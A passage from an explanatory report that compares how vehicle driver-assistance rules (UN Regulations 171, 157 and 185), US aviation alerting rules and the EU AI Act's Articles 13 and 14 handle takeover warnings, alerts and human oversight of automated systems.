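|---|---|
| 3.0 s | The camera detects that the lane markings end 60 metres ahead; a tone sounds, with "Steer now: no lane markings" |
| 4.8 s | The markings end, the steering assistance fades out and the car starts to drift |
| 5.0 s | The latest time for an eyes-on warning |
| 6.4 s | The car reaches the barrier, after drifting 0.9 metres sideways at 0.55 m/s |

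The alert is clear, states the required action first and appears as soon as the car detects the limit. It gives the driver 3.4 seconds to take over. The manufacturer could argue that this is an "appropriate lead time" because drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over, and a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road.

But holding a device adds about 1.33 seconds, which brings the average to roughly 4.05 seconds. A typical driver in her position would start steering about 0.65 seconds after hitting the barrier. The eyes-on warning would not have saved her either, because the car could legally give it as late as two seconds after the alert.

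Regulation 171 requires the system to stay controllable, taking account of the driver's potential reaction time. It doesn't specify which driver, so one authority might accept a design that allows for the average driver's reaction time, while a stricter one could reject it for not allowing the time a distracted driver needs.

The car must already monitor where the driver is looking, so it could use the same equipment to warn her sooner when she looks away at high speed, and slow down until she looks back. Under Regulation 157, a car that reached the same roadworks would have to keep control while it prompted her to take over, or begin to stop. That is much better for the driver, provided the car can stay on course without the markings.

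### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, covering even cars that never need a driver to take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. They were not yet in force in early October. One is the future Regulation 185, which a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) calls a draft and gives countries six months to object to. The other is a technical regulation that countries have to write into their own laws.

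In cars that may need the user to take over, UN rules require the system to check that the user is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the software supplier AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits, monitoring on the road, and the manufacturer's *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. This gives designers more freedom, but it also makes the quality of the manufacturer's own testing more important, because a weak experiment on a display could become part of the safety case.

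### China and the United States

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for driver assistance that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, as Regulation 171 does. In January 2026, China's representative told the UNECE working party that the country was still developing the standard and watching Regulation 171 closely.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, rather than obtaining type approval from the government. None of those standards specifies what a driver-assistance display must show, so designers can choose, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

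NHTSA's investigations can reveal problems that documents and track tests miss, because the agency examines what happened to real drivers. But they are slow and usually start after people have crashed. NHTSA was still asking basic questions about Tesla's visibility warnings more than a year and a half after opening its investigation.

A recall doesn't guarantee a good design. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not prevent misuse, and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

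The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complains that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving automated systems. A display that met an authority's requirements on paper might therefore keep failing drivers without anyone noticing the pattern.

### Aircraft controls and alerts

US rules for airliners are less specific than Regulation 171 about deadlines but more demanding about what the crew must be able to understand. 14 CFR 25.1302, in force since 2013, requires the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely do everything the equipment is for. In particular:

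- Controls and information must be clear, and usable as quickly as the task demands.
- Pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions when safety depends on it.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the design must help pilots manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make.

The unclear HOLD label on the Asiana Boeing 777 would be hard to defend under the second and third requirements, but the 777 was certified in 1995, long before the rule existed.

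14 CFR 25.1322 covers alerts. An alert must let the crew identify the problem and work out what to do, even when several alerts appear together. The rule sorts alerts by urgency:

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

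Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, so a silent yellow message would not be enough for a caution. The rule also requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. It sets no limit on how many are acceptable and doesn't specify how early an alert must come.

Before it certifies an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the manufacturer's evidence, which can include analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests. But new versions of old aircraft do not always have to meet newer requirements. The 737 MAX is based on a 1960s design, and the FAA exempted it from parts of the current alerting rule.

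### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU AI Act applies similar ideas to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must explain how accurate the system is, when it may become risky to use and how people are supposed to oversee it. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to:

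- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Neither article specifies a display, a response time or an acceptable error rate. Many providers can assess their own systems, but some systems, including certain biometric ones, need an outside assessment.

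The two articles can also conflict. A provider that published a model's workings would have a good argument that it had met Article 13, but the apartment-price experiments suggest that doing so might make the oversight required by Article 14 harder. The only way to find out is to test whether users catch errors, and neither article explicitly requires such a test.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

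Even then, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to AI safety components in cars covered by type approval. The Act leaves those components to the EU's vehicle laws, and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. It treats civil aircraft similarly.
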